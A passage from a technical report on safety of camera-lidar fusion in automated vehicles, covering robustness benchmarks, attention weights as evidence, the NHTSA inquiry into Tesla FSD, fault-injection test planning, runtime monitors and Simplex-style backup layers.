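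| Network | Both sensors | No lidar | Lidar only for the front 120° | No cameras | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 59.7 | 67.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 65.6 |

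In the partial lidar column, the first four networks kept about a third of their score when the lidar covered a third of the circle. That suggests they detected almost nothing to the sides and rear, even though the cameras there were working normally. DeepInteraction and SparseFusion use attention to combine the sensors, but attention did not make the cameras compensate for the missing lidar.

CMT and MoME, which were both trained with modality dropout, did much better. How a network is trained seems to matter more than whether it uses attention. The test procedure may matter too, because Ren and colleagues report 11.6 for TransFusion without lidar, while Park and colleagues report 0.0.

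No fusion network in the comparison scored above 63.6 without cameras. Zhao and colleagues list TransFusion-L, which uses only lidar, at 65.1 on the same validation recordings. A fusion network that loses its cameras can do worse than a lidar-only network, which counts against treating the fusion network as two redundant channels.

By contrast, having both sensors usually helped in bad weather. Park and colleagues tested this on versions of the recordings with fog, snow or sun glare added by software.

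| Added weather | Best camera-only network | Best lidar-only network | Six fusion networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 53.2 to 67.9 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 52.7 to 63.5 |
| Sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 55.1 to 65.2 |

The exception is snow, where the weakest fusion network, FUTR3D, scored lower than the best lidar-only network. The networks differ in many other ways, so this result does not prove that the camera made FUTR3D worse. It is also uncertain how well artificial snow represents real snow, which can stick to a lens or cover a radar.

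In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of attention by changing only the fusion step of BEVFusion. They froze the encoders and trained the later layers on a mix of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data. One version averaged the camera and lidar features with equal weights. Another used cross-attention, in which queries come from one sensor and keys and values from the other. They then applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table shows results at the highest strength, measured by the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

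| Corruption | Original BEVFusion | Averaging | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Fog in the camera images | 0.345 | 0.357 | 0.374 |
| Motion blur | 0.499 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned | 0.424 | 0.441 | 0.422 |
| Camera and lidar out of step in time | 0.468 | 0.471 | 0.479 |

Both BEVFusion and the averaging version score about 0.70 on clean data, and corruption lowers their scores much more than the choice of fusion step changes them. Cross-attention did slightly better than averaging in 11 of the 15 tests, but averaging did better at all three levels of misalignment, which is relevant to a vehicle whose calibration may drift.

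Essl and colleagues nevertheless rank averaging first, at 0.768 against 0.754 for cross-attention. They divide each score under corruption by the score on clean data, so cross-attention's better performance on clean data lowers its ratio. The scores they list for averaging give a ratio of about 0.763, not 0.768, which would put averaging just behind the older UniBEV network at 0.766.

Ratios of this kind can be badly misleading. When Park and colleagues ran three decoders in parallel and selected among their outputs by confidence, mAP on clean data fell from 70.3 to 33.4. But the ratio rose to 113%, because the network now performed poorly under all conditions.

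Training with missing sensors gave mixed results. Without cameras, the averaging version reached an mAP of 64.5, compared with 56.4 for BEVFusion. Without lidar, it reached 20.0, above BEVFusion's 1.1 but below UniBEV's 35. The camera encoder came from BEVFusion and was frozen, which may have kept it from improving.

Zhao and colleagues report that SARFusion did best in every degraded condition they tested, including fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight. It extends MoME by estimating the condition of the whole scene as well as the data around each object. On normal recordings it scored 71.1, but that comparison leaves out MoME, which scored 71.2.

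Deliberate attacks are a harder test because an attacker looks for the input that the fusion step handles worst. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024) changed only the camera images and still degraded the detections of all six camera-lidar networks it attacked. Similarly, an attacker who controls one channel in the toy example can remove the pedestrian from the fused output, but cannot change a 2-out-of-3 vote while the other two channels are right.

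### Attention weights as evidence

Logged attention weights are not enough on their own to show that a network ignored a blinded camera, because a weight covers only part of a sensor's influence. A vector's contribution to the sum also depends on its length, so a vector of length 5 with a weight of 0.1 contributes more than a vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.9. After the first shared layer, a vector that started as camera data may also contain lidar information.

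Sometimes the weights cannot express a preference between sensors at all. In the cross-attention version tested by Essl and colleagues, the fused features are

$$\mathbf F=\mathbf F_{\text{lidar}}+\gamma\,W\,\text{Attention}(\text{lidar queries, camera keys, camera values}).$$

The lidar features always pass through in full. The attention weights only determine which parts of the camera data to use, and they add up to 1 even if every camera is covered in mud. The factor $\gamma$ could reduce the cameras' total share, but it is a single learned number, the same in every scene. These weights would not show that the network had rejected a camera.

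Researchers in language processing have argued about a similar question. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one wrong. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce them. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation.

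A safety case must establish what the output would have been if one sensor had been wrong. Weights from ordinary driving cannot provide this information, as the first row of the toy table shows. All three channels output 0.9, so every possible set of weights gives 0.9.

MoME is a better test case because its choice is explicit. It has one decoder for camera data, one for lidar data and one for both, and a small router sends each query to one of them. Park and colleagues counted how many queries went to each decoder.

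| Condition | Combined decoder | Lidar decoder | Camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar only for the front 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Sunlight | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router responds sensibly to missing data. When the lidar covers only a third of the circle, it sends 62% of the queries to the camera decoder. But it treats snow and glare almost exactly like normal driving, and in fog it relies on the combined decoder even more than usual. Park and colleagues removed the lidar from a third of the training examples and the cameras from another third, and trained the router to choose the combined decoder whenever both were present. The router therefore learned to recognise missing sensors, but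 in fog both sensors are still present.

MoME still scored 67.9 in fog, slightly more than CMT's 66.3. The router is very unlikely to explain the difference, because it sent 99% of the queries to the same decoder. Someone who saw only the fog score might have credited the router with choosing the more reliable sensor.

Zhao and colleagues address this weakness by training SARFusion's router on degraded data as well as missing data, and by matching its estimate of the scene to short text descriptions of the conditions. This should help with the kinds of degradation in the training set. For other kinds, developers can repeat the check that revealed MoME's weakness by deliberately degrading one sensor and recording whether the weights move away from it and whether the output is still right. If the weights and the output do not change together, the weights are useful for debugging but should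 not be used as evidence in the safety case.

### Do extra sensors create contention?

Tesla draws a different conclusion from the difficulty of combining sensors and drives on cameras alone. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an overview labelled as AI-generated, reports that he also argues that conflicting sensor data confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. People often call this problem sensor contention.

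An extra sensor can indeed make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 metre, a second sensor has a typical error of 3 metres, and the errors are independent. A plain average has an error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}}{2}\approx1.6\text{ metres},$$

which is worse than the camera alone. With the best weights, 90% for the camera and 10% for the other sensor, the error is 0.95 metres. The second sensor now helps, but so little that a company testing mainly in good weather might well decide to drop it.

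Suppose fog increases the camera's error to 10 metres. The combined error is 2.9 metres if the system adjusts its weights to the fog, and 9 metres if it keeps its clear-weather weights. Most of the second sensor's benefit therefore comes in poor conditions, and only if the system detects them. Musk's claim about radar may have been true of how Tesla combined the sensors at the time, but that would be a reason to combine them better.

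Removing a sensor also removes the disagreement without removing the error. If a camera misses a stopped car and a radar detects it, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down. With the camera alone, the car is still missed, and there is no conflicting reading to make the vehicle slow down.

Mobileye's separate channels avoid contention inside the perception network. The company describes the camera channel as the backbone, with the radar-lidar channel added for safety. Shashua argues that a vehicle can keep driving after one channel fails, while a vehicle with early fusion would have to stop immediately. Separating the channels only partly answers Musk's objection, because they can still disagree about a pedestrian, and someone has to choose a rule for that case.

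Waymo's driverless robotaxis use laser sensors as well as cameras, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Waymo's service is good evidence that engineers can manage disagreement between sensors well enough to run a fleet, but it does not show which method other developers should use.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining the opposite risk, that a camera-only system does not detect when its cameras cannot see. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to supervise it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The analysis focuses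 on whether FSD can detect that its performance has degraded and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that by then the regulator had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise that glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Because of gaps in Tesla's data, NHTSA suspects that there were more crashes than the company reported.

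NHTSA asked Tesla for further information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, one of the letter's 24 requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and the deadline was 12 August. The document's contents are not public. 试驾备忘录's overview, from December 2026, mentions no outcome. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

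The inquiry shows how hard it is to detect poor visibility with only one kind of sensor, because the software has to infer the fog from the same images that the fog has degraded. It does not test whether radar would have prevented the crashes. The driver is supposed to be the backup, but human eyes also rely on visible light, so glare or fog can impair the cameras and the driver at once. The driver is therefore a rather poor second channel in these conditions, even with a timely warning.

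### Comparing the remedies

Designers can restrict the power of a learned fusion step in several ways. The next table shows them applied to the toy example, again with a pedestrian present and a limit of 0.5.

| Remedy | First channel wrong | First two blinded by fog | What the safety case still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, 2-out-of-3 vote | detects | misses | Two channels rarely fail together |
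| Late fusion, any channel can trigger | detects | detects | The ghosts from all three are tolerable |
| Attention, no channel above 44% | detects (0.53) | misses (0.42) | The limit also holds after later layers |
| Attention, with channels switched off by a health signal | misses, unless the signal flags the first channel | detects | The signal is reliable and independent |
| Attention, with a vote that can also trigger | detects | detects | The ghosts from both are tolerable |

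**Late fusion** keeps the channels testable, but the rule for combining their predictions has to be chosen carefully. Taking the most confident answer is a bad rule. According to Park and colleagues, the fall to 33.4 occurred because confidence values were not comparable between decoders, so one decoder's 0.9 might be no more reliable than another's 0.6. Running all three decoders also raised the computing time from 270 to 310 milliseconds. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 56 centimetres in the extra 40 milliseconds, which seems an acceptable delay in exchange for separate predictions.

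**Bounded weights** stop one channel from dominating. The simplest kind is averaging with fixed equal weights, as in one of Essl and colleagues' versions. The 44% weight limit in the table makes attention behave like the 2-out-of-3 vote, including its failure in fog. No other weight limit avoids the conflict, because a wrong channel's weight must stay below 47% for the system to tolerate the error, while a channel that alone sees the pedestrian needs more than 53% for her to be detected. Lowering the detection limit to 0.35 and allowing weights of up to 60% solves both cases, but then the vehicle also brakes when a single channel confidently reports a ghost. Designers therefore face the same choice between misses and ghosts as with a fixed rule.

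A limit on the weights does not bound a sensor's influence if its vectors can be of any length, or if later layers amplify small differences. Developers would also have to limit the vectors' length and the amplification, and prove that these limits hold.

**Gating** reduces or removes a channel when it appears unreliable. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) estimates each sensor's reliability and adjusts its contribution accordingly. Essl and colleagues' network skips the fusion step when one sensor is missing. This works for a broken cable but not for a camera in fog, which still delivers images and therefore counts as present.

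If a network estimates the camera's health from the camera's own images, one misleading image can corrupt both the detection and the gate. A dirt sensor on the lens or a separate visibility meter would be more independent. The gate also needs a safe response to its own failures, because a false alarm could switch off the only channel that detects the pedestrian. When the health signal is uncertain, slowing down is better than ignoring a channel.

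Comparing redundant sensors with each other can also provide a health signal. Holst (2024), in *Redundancy-orchestrated Information Fusion*, groups industrial sensors that measure the same thing, then detects and discounts those that deviate before a learned model receives the data. In tests with artificial drift, noise, outliers and offsets, this improved robustness by up to 4%, measured by how little the fused output changed rather than by its accuracy. The method requires real redundancy within each group, and it would have failed on flight 888T because the two frozen sensors agreed with each other.

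The voter that bypasses the fusion network to make ASIL decomposition possible can also serve as **an independent check**. In the last row of the table, the vehicle brakes if either the attention-based output or the 2-out-of-3 vote detects a pedestrian. In the toy example, each compensates for the other's failure. However, the check is only as independent as its inputs. Separate decoders, trained separately, would be a better basis for it than MoME's three decoders, which share weights according to Park and colleagues' implementation notes. If they do, one learned mistake could affect all three.

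The example vehicle has only two channels, so its check cannot use a majority. It can trigger gentle braking when either channel detects the pedestrian, and hard braking only when the fused output or the other channel confirms the detection. Suppose that at 30 km/h one channel first detects her 25 metres ahead, and the vehicle immediately slows at 2 metres per second squared. It would stop after about 17 metres, even without confirmation. At 50 km/h it would need 48 metres, so the developers have to lower the speed, require earlier detection or accept hard braking when only one channel has detected her.

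## Testing operation with a channel lost and keeping the evidence valid

Removing a sensor from recorded data shows only what a network outputs without it, but the fail-operational claim covers the whole vehicle, which has to detect the failure and keep avoiding pedestrians until it has stopped somewhere safe. Developers therefore have to disturb each channel while the vehicle is driving, first in simulation and then on a closed track with dummy pedestrians.

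### Five ways to lose a channel

| Fault | How to produce it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Unplug the sensor | The other channel has to do the task alone at once |
| Frozen | Repeat the last image or scan with fresh timestamps | Every message looks valid |
| Delayed | Hold the data back by 50, 200 and 500 milliseconds | Moving pedestrians appear where they used to be |
| Misaligned | Turn the sensor by 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees | The channels still work, but their detections no longer match |
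| Partly degraded | Cover part of the lens or delete some lidar beams | Good data from the rest of the sensor hide the gap |

A frozen sensor is harder for a vehicle to detect than missing data, as with the two frozen vanes on flight 888T. While the vehicle moves, a frozen lidar scan keeps every object at the same distance, so a parked car appears to drive off at the vehicle's own speed. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that would probably catch this, because it tests whether each object's acceleration, turn rate and next position are physically possible. But while the vehicle waits at an empty crossing, a frozen scan looks the same as a correct one. The test plan should include that case, with a dummy that moves onto the crossing after the freeze.

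Developers should test partial faults at least as much as complete ones. Software may switch to the camera when the lidar stops sending, yet continue to rely on a lidar that has lost a third of its beams. Developers should increase each fault in steps until the vehicle fails, to find a limit that workshops can use, such as the largest tolerable calibration error. They also have to test the lidar-radar channel three times, with a faulty lidar, with a faulty radar, and with both faulty.

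For each run, testers should record whether the vehicle would have hit anyone, how long it took to react to the fault, whether it braked unnecessarily and where it stopped. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for these records. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a KITTI street scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones. Its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%, but neither figure shows that it missed a cyclist who was in danger. The paper's own metric gives the scene a score of zero. That seems right, but a zero cannot show whether a later version is slightly better, so developers will also need the ordinary counts.

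### Choosing among 1,280 cases

If the camera, lidar and radar can each be working, missing, delayed or partly degraded, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Testing each combination in 20 driving conditions, such as rain at night, would take 1,280 cases.

| Faulty sensors | Combinations | Over 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| One | 9 | 180 |
| Two | 27 | 540 |
| Three | 27 | 540 |

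Adding the frozen and misaligned states raises the number of cases from 1,280 to 4,320. One run per case is also too few. To show at the 5% level that the vehicle fails in at most 1 of 100 encounters, developers need about 300 failure-free encounters per case, or 384,000 for the original 1,280 cases.

Pairwise testing, a common method for software, selects runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here that takes 80 runs, because each of the 20 conditions must be paired with each of a sensor's four states. But those runs cover only a quarter of the combinations of one condition with the states of two particular sensors. Most of the runs also have two or three faulty sensors, so a vehicle could pass by stopping, and engineers would struggle to trace any failure to its cause.

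The developers of this vehicle would do better to start by testing the 200 cases that have at most one faulty sensor. They can then add double faults with a known shared cause, such as mud covering both the camera and the lidar, and finally a random sample of the other cases. If 59 sampled cases all pass, the developers can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of those other cases would fail. Since there are roughly 1,000 of them, up to about 50 could still fail, and the sample would not show which ones.

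Cao and colleagues found that detection depends more on lidar behind the vehicle than in front of it, so a lost-lidar test with pedestrian dummies only in front would miss the harder case of reversing out of a driveway.

The plan leaves the vehicle's behavior unproved in untested cases, at fault strengths between the tested steps, and when a second fault begins while the vehicle is still reacting to the first. Developers can reduce the problem by having the vehicle stop as soon as it detects a second fault. They then only have to prove that it would detect the faults and could stop safely with two faulty sensors.

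### Dormant faults and the interval between checks

If the lidar-radar channel fails and the camera still finds every pedestrian, the combined output looks correct. The fault stays dormant until the camera misses somebody. Good results from the complete system therefore do not show that both channels work.

The exposure to a double failure depends on how often the vehicle checks each channel separately. Let the channels fail at rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and let $T$ be the driving time between checks. A fault begins on average halfway between two checks, so it stays dormant for $T/2$. The formula for overlapping failures then gives a double-failure rate of

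$$\lambda_A\lambda_B\left(\frac T2+\frac T2\right)=\lambda_A\lambda_B T.$$

The table assumes that each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours. The last column is for a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive five hours a day, like the one Shashua imagines.

| Each channel checked | One double failure per vehicle in | One double failure in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|
| every second | 360 billion hours | 2,000 years |
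| every hour | 100 million hours | 200 days |
| every day | 20 million hours | 40 days |
| every month | 670,000 hours | 32 hours |

These figures are too optimistic if the check overlooks some faults. Suppose an hourly self-test finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until a monthly service after 150 hours of driving. The average fault then lasts

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times75=7.95\text{ hours},$$

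and a double failure occurs once in about 6.3 million hours. The tenth of the faults that the self-test overlooks causes 94% of the exposure. Running the self-test every minute would hardly help, whereas finding half of the overlooked faults would almost halve the risk.

A useful check therefore has to test whether the channel performs its intended function. A self-test that confirms the lidar is sending data will not detect that the lidar points one degree too far left. The vehicle could compare each channel's detections with the mapped positions of lamp posts, or drive past a dummy pedestrian whenever it leaves the depot. If a network fuses the sensors internally, each encoder needs its own decoder so that the channels can be checked separately. Otherwise, the check will again test only the combined output.

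### What disagreement reveals

Between checks, the channels can monitor each other by comparing their detections. The comparison catches errors that the channels do not share, but it raises no alarm if both miss the same pedestrian.

The detection counts of Cao and colleagues indicate roughly how often that happens. The next table shows the share of one detector's misses that the other would have revealed, calculated from those counts.

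| Distance of the object | Camera misses revealed by lidar | Lidar misses revealed by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 72% | 67% |
| 10 to 30 m | 54% | 36% |
| 30 to 50 m | 43% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 24% | 6% |

Across all distances, the lidar would have revealed 36% of the camera's pedestrian misses. These counts include half-hidden objects, so they probably understate the value of comparing the two sensors for people in the vehicle's path. The trend is still a problem because a vehicle at 50 km/h needs a warning well before the last 10 metres.

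Ghost detections also make the channels disagree. If the camera produces two ghosts an hour and the lidar-radar channel three, the monitor raises about five false alarms an hour. It can also be hard to tell which channel is at fault. A single disagreement is enough reason to slow down, but switching a channel off requires a persistent pattern of disagreement.

### Other monitors and their false alarms

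*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys what else a monitor can examine.

| What the monitor examines | Good at finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Noise, water drops, unusual light | Unusual data can be harmless, and ordinary data can still lead to a miss |
| Activations inside the network | Inputs that the network handles badly | Nobody knows in advance which layer to examine |
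| Predictions over time | Objects that flicker or jump | A pedestrian whom the network never detects does not flicker |
| The network's own uncertainty | Unclear cases | Fast estimates are unreliable and reliable ones too slow |
| Data from another sensor | Missing or misplaced objects | Geometry alone cannot confirm what kind of object it is |

Ferreira and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

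*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports unusually complete figures for a monitor of the second kind. The monitor tracks a lidar detector's activations over several frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user. In the test, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of 6,019 frames.

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm |
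|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 90% setting, about four out of five alarms would be false, and the alarm would be on in 68% of all frames, which is too often for a vehicle to brake every time. Yatbaz and colleagues fairly describe the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation. The obvious alternative, using the detector's highest confidence score, did worse than guessing. They suspect this is because busy scenes contain both more misses and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

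Much better figures come from Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, who paired the learned lidar detector PointPillars with a monitor that relies mainly on geometry. It has four steps:

1. Follow the lidar points outwards along the road and treat a slope of more than 5 degrees as the start of an obstacle.
2. Keep every point that clearly belongs to something above the road but too low to drive under.
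3. Let two neural networks decide about ambiguous points. They can add points to the obstacles but cannot remove those kept in step 2.
4. Mark the remaining points on a grid and compare it with the detector's list of objects.

The test covered only the area where an object could soon matter, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, PointPillars missed 34 of 3,046 objects and made 45 false detections. With the monitor, misses fell to 4 and false detections rose to 85. Overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray from other cars caused some of the monitor's false detections.

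The four remaining misses were vehicles almost hidden behind other cars, so they probably posed no danger. However, the total stayed at four whatever the detector's confidence limit, and the monitor also missed four when used alone. Either PointPillars always missed the same four, or the monitor deleted them from the list of detections. Deletion is possible, since the monitor reduced false detections from 224 to 179 at the lowest limit. An assessor should ask about this, because a monitor that can delete objects can also create misses. The monitor also uses the same lidar as the detector, so it offers no protection if the lidar fails.

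### The cost of a false alarm

Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, and describe three measures of that effect: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. In simple counts, the lidar monitor recovers 30 missed objects, leaves 4 undetected and adds 40 false detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available.

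Small error rates add up quickly at runtime. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on one frame in 1,000 will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring the alarm to last for several frames reduces false alarms but delays the reaction to a real miss.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human is dangerous when there is little time, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to take over. Drivers may also learn to ignore real handovers if false ones are frequent. For a driverless vehicle in a city, easing off the accelerator is usually the least harmful first response, and the test plan should include false alarms with another car following closely.

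### A simple layer behind a learned one

A learned channel can have a non-learned backup. A Simplex design pairs a complex component that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify, and the simple one takes over when necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends Perception Simplex, an earlier version for obstacle detection.

The safety layer in Perception Simplex groups lidar points by geometry, without a neural network. Under stated conditions, it provably detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

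$$y\ge kx+b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and its settings. The vehicle must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. To see what this means, take made-up values of $k$ = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.2 metres. The layer then detects a child 1 metre tall from up to 80 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.4 metres high, only from 20 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle could drive at about 100 km/h if it had to stop only for the child, and at 46 km/h if it had to stop for both.

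Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it may stop for an object in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem with two links between the layers. The safety layer sends the positions of detected obstacles to the learned planner and requests a new plan, which the vehicle follows only if the safety layer can verify it. Otherwise, the vehicle brakes. The learned layer sends its estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

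The second link makes a verified safety function rely on an unverified network, which breaks a common rule. To decide when this is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph with arrows from each function to those that depend on it. The safety layer may use a learned output only if no path of arrows connects that output with the learned obstacle detector, in either direction. This excludes anything upstream of the detector, such as shared preprocessing, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its backup.

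If the learned obstacle detector fails but everything else works, the failure provably cannot lead to an unsafe action. The proof assumes that all sensors work, lane detection is correct, and obstacles stand still or move away from the vehicle.

Lane detection may fail as well. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error makes the vehicle act unsafely, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$.

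| Design | Probability of an unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3$ | 51% |

Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but in this example it is large. It matters little only if the two errors rarely coincide, and their graph does not guarantee that. In their test, one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections. A fault in shared layers could corrupt both outputs, even though neither depends on the other. An analysis of shared causes would have to cover such faults.

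Bansal and colleagues ran their main experiments in the CARLA simulator, in clear weather and without traffic. They made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle and tested each design ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 |

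In a different simulator, a vehicle using the replanning link completed 29 of 39 routes despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet tested both links in one vehicle. The lane link clearly made the safety layer less obstructive, at least in the scenario tested. The collision results are much weaker evidence. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, so the safety claim has to rest on the proof and its assumptions.

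Those assumptions exclude much of what the pedestrian-detecting vehicle needs. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is not a stationary obstacle, and a frozen lidar would disable the safety layer along with the lidar-radar channel. The layer could still guard against stationary obstacles at low speed, much like the possibly perfect third channel, but it should preferably have its own lidar.

### Ensembles that may decline to answer

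A group of networks can also give no answer. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues arranged three small networks in a row to recognise German road signs. Before each one, a separate network estimates how likely that network is to be right. If the estimate is too low, the image moves on to the next network, and if all three estimates are too low, the system rejects the image.

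| 12,630 test images | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three networks, rejection allowed | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Without rejection, the three networks were right 67.3% of the time, so the additional networks alone raised accuracy by less than five percentage points. Most of the reduction in errors came from rejecting signs. The rejections were reasonably well chosen, since the first network would have misread 73% of the rejected signs. But the system still misread 11% of the signs it accepted.

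Rejecting a network's output is useful only if the vehicle has a safe alternative to acting on it. The vehicle can slow down for an unreadable sign, though doing so for more than a quarter of all signs would be tiresome. Pedestrian detection has a further problem, because a network that misses a pedestrian entirely produces no detection to reject. A rejected object should count as an obstacle until another channel identifies it, and the safety case needs a separate figure for pedestrians who triggered neither a detection nor a rejection.

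### What has to be proved again after a change

This evidence applies to one version of the vehicle. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, found that the accuracy of lane-change prediction networks could fall by up to 70% when they were moved from one set of motorway recordings to another. Fine-tuning on the new recordings involved a trade-off with performance on the old ones. A team that retrains a camera network for a new city therefore has to test it again in the old one.

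The table shows which of the first four claims in the safety case a change reopens.

| Change | Each channel is good enough alone | The channels rarely fail together | Fusion keeps a correct channel's contribution | The vehicle survives the loss of a channel | Field data that would reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor | Yes, for its channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both channels detect pedestrians later in the same weather |
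| Retrained encoder | Yes, for its channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | The retrained channel finds fewer of the pedestrians that the other misses |
| Shared pretrained backbone | Yes, for both | Yes, with a new analysis of shared causes | Yes | Yes | Both channels make the same unusual mistake |
| Retuned fusion layer | No, if the channels' own outputs are unchanged | No, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian appears in one channel's log but not in the fused output |

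The fifth claim, that the evidence stays valid after updates, holds for a release only once the developers have repeated these tests. They can cover much of the fusion column by replaying recorded detections if the system uses a simple voter, but learned fusion has to be tested again with sensors missing and with sensors giving wrong data.

The most valuable regression test is still to rerun the recordings in which only one channel found the pedestrian. The developers should keep some of these recordings out of training, or the new network may pass because it has learned them.

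Joint misses are hard to count in the field. Even if an update doubled the example log's rate of 24 in 10,000, the developers would need about 10,000 labelled encounters after the update to be fairly sure of the increase. Three signals that are easier to measure can warn them earlier.

Late detections are probably the best of these. If the road was clear and a pedestrian must have been visible at 40 metres, but both channels first report her at 10, both missed her for 30 metres. Software can find such cases without annotators by following each track backwards through the recording. The method works only for pedestrians whom at least one channel eventually detects.

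The previous version of the camera network can keep running in the background, without controlling the vehicle, as a check on the new channels. It will sometimes detect a pedestrian whom both new channels miss, but it will not reveal blind spots that it shares with them.

A fall in disagreements between channels is easy to misread. If the number of pedestrians found by only one channel drops from 302 to 150 in 10,000, both channels may have improved, or they may have become more alike and now miss the same people. Until labelled encounters show which explanation is right, the developers should not report the drop as an improvement and should limit the new version to a small part of the fleet.
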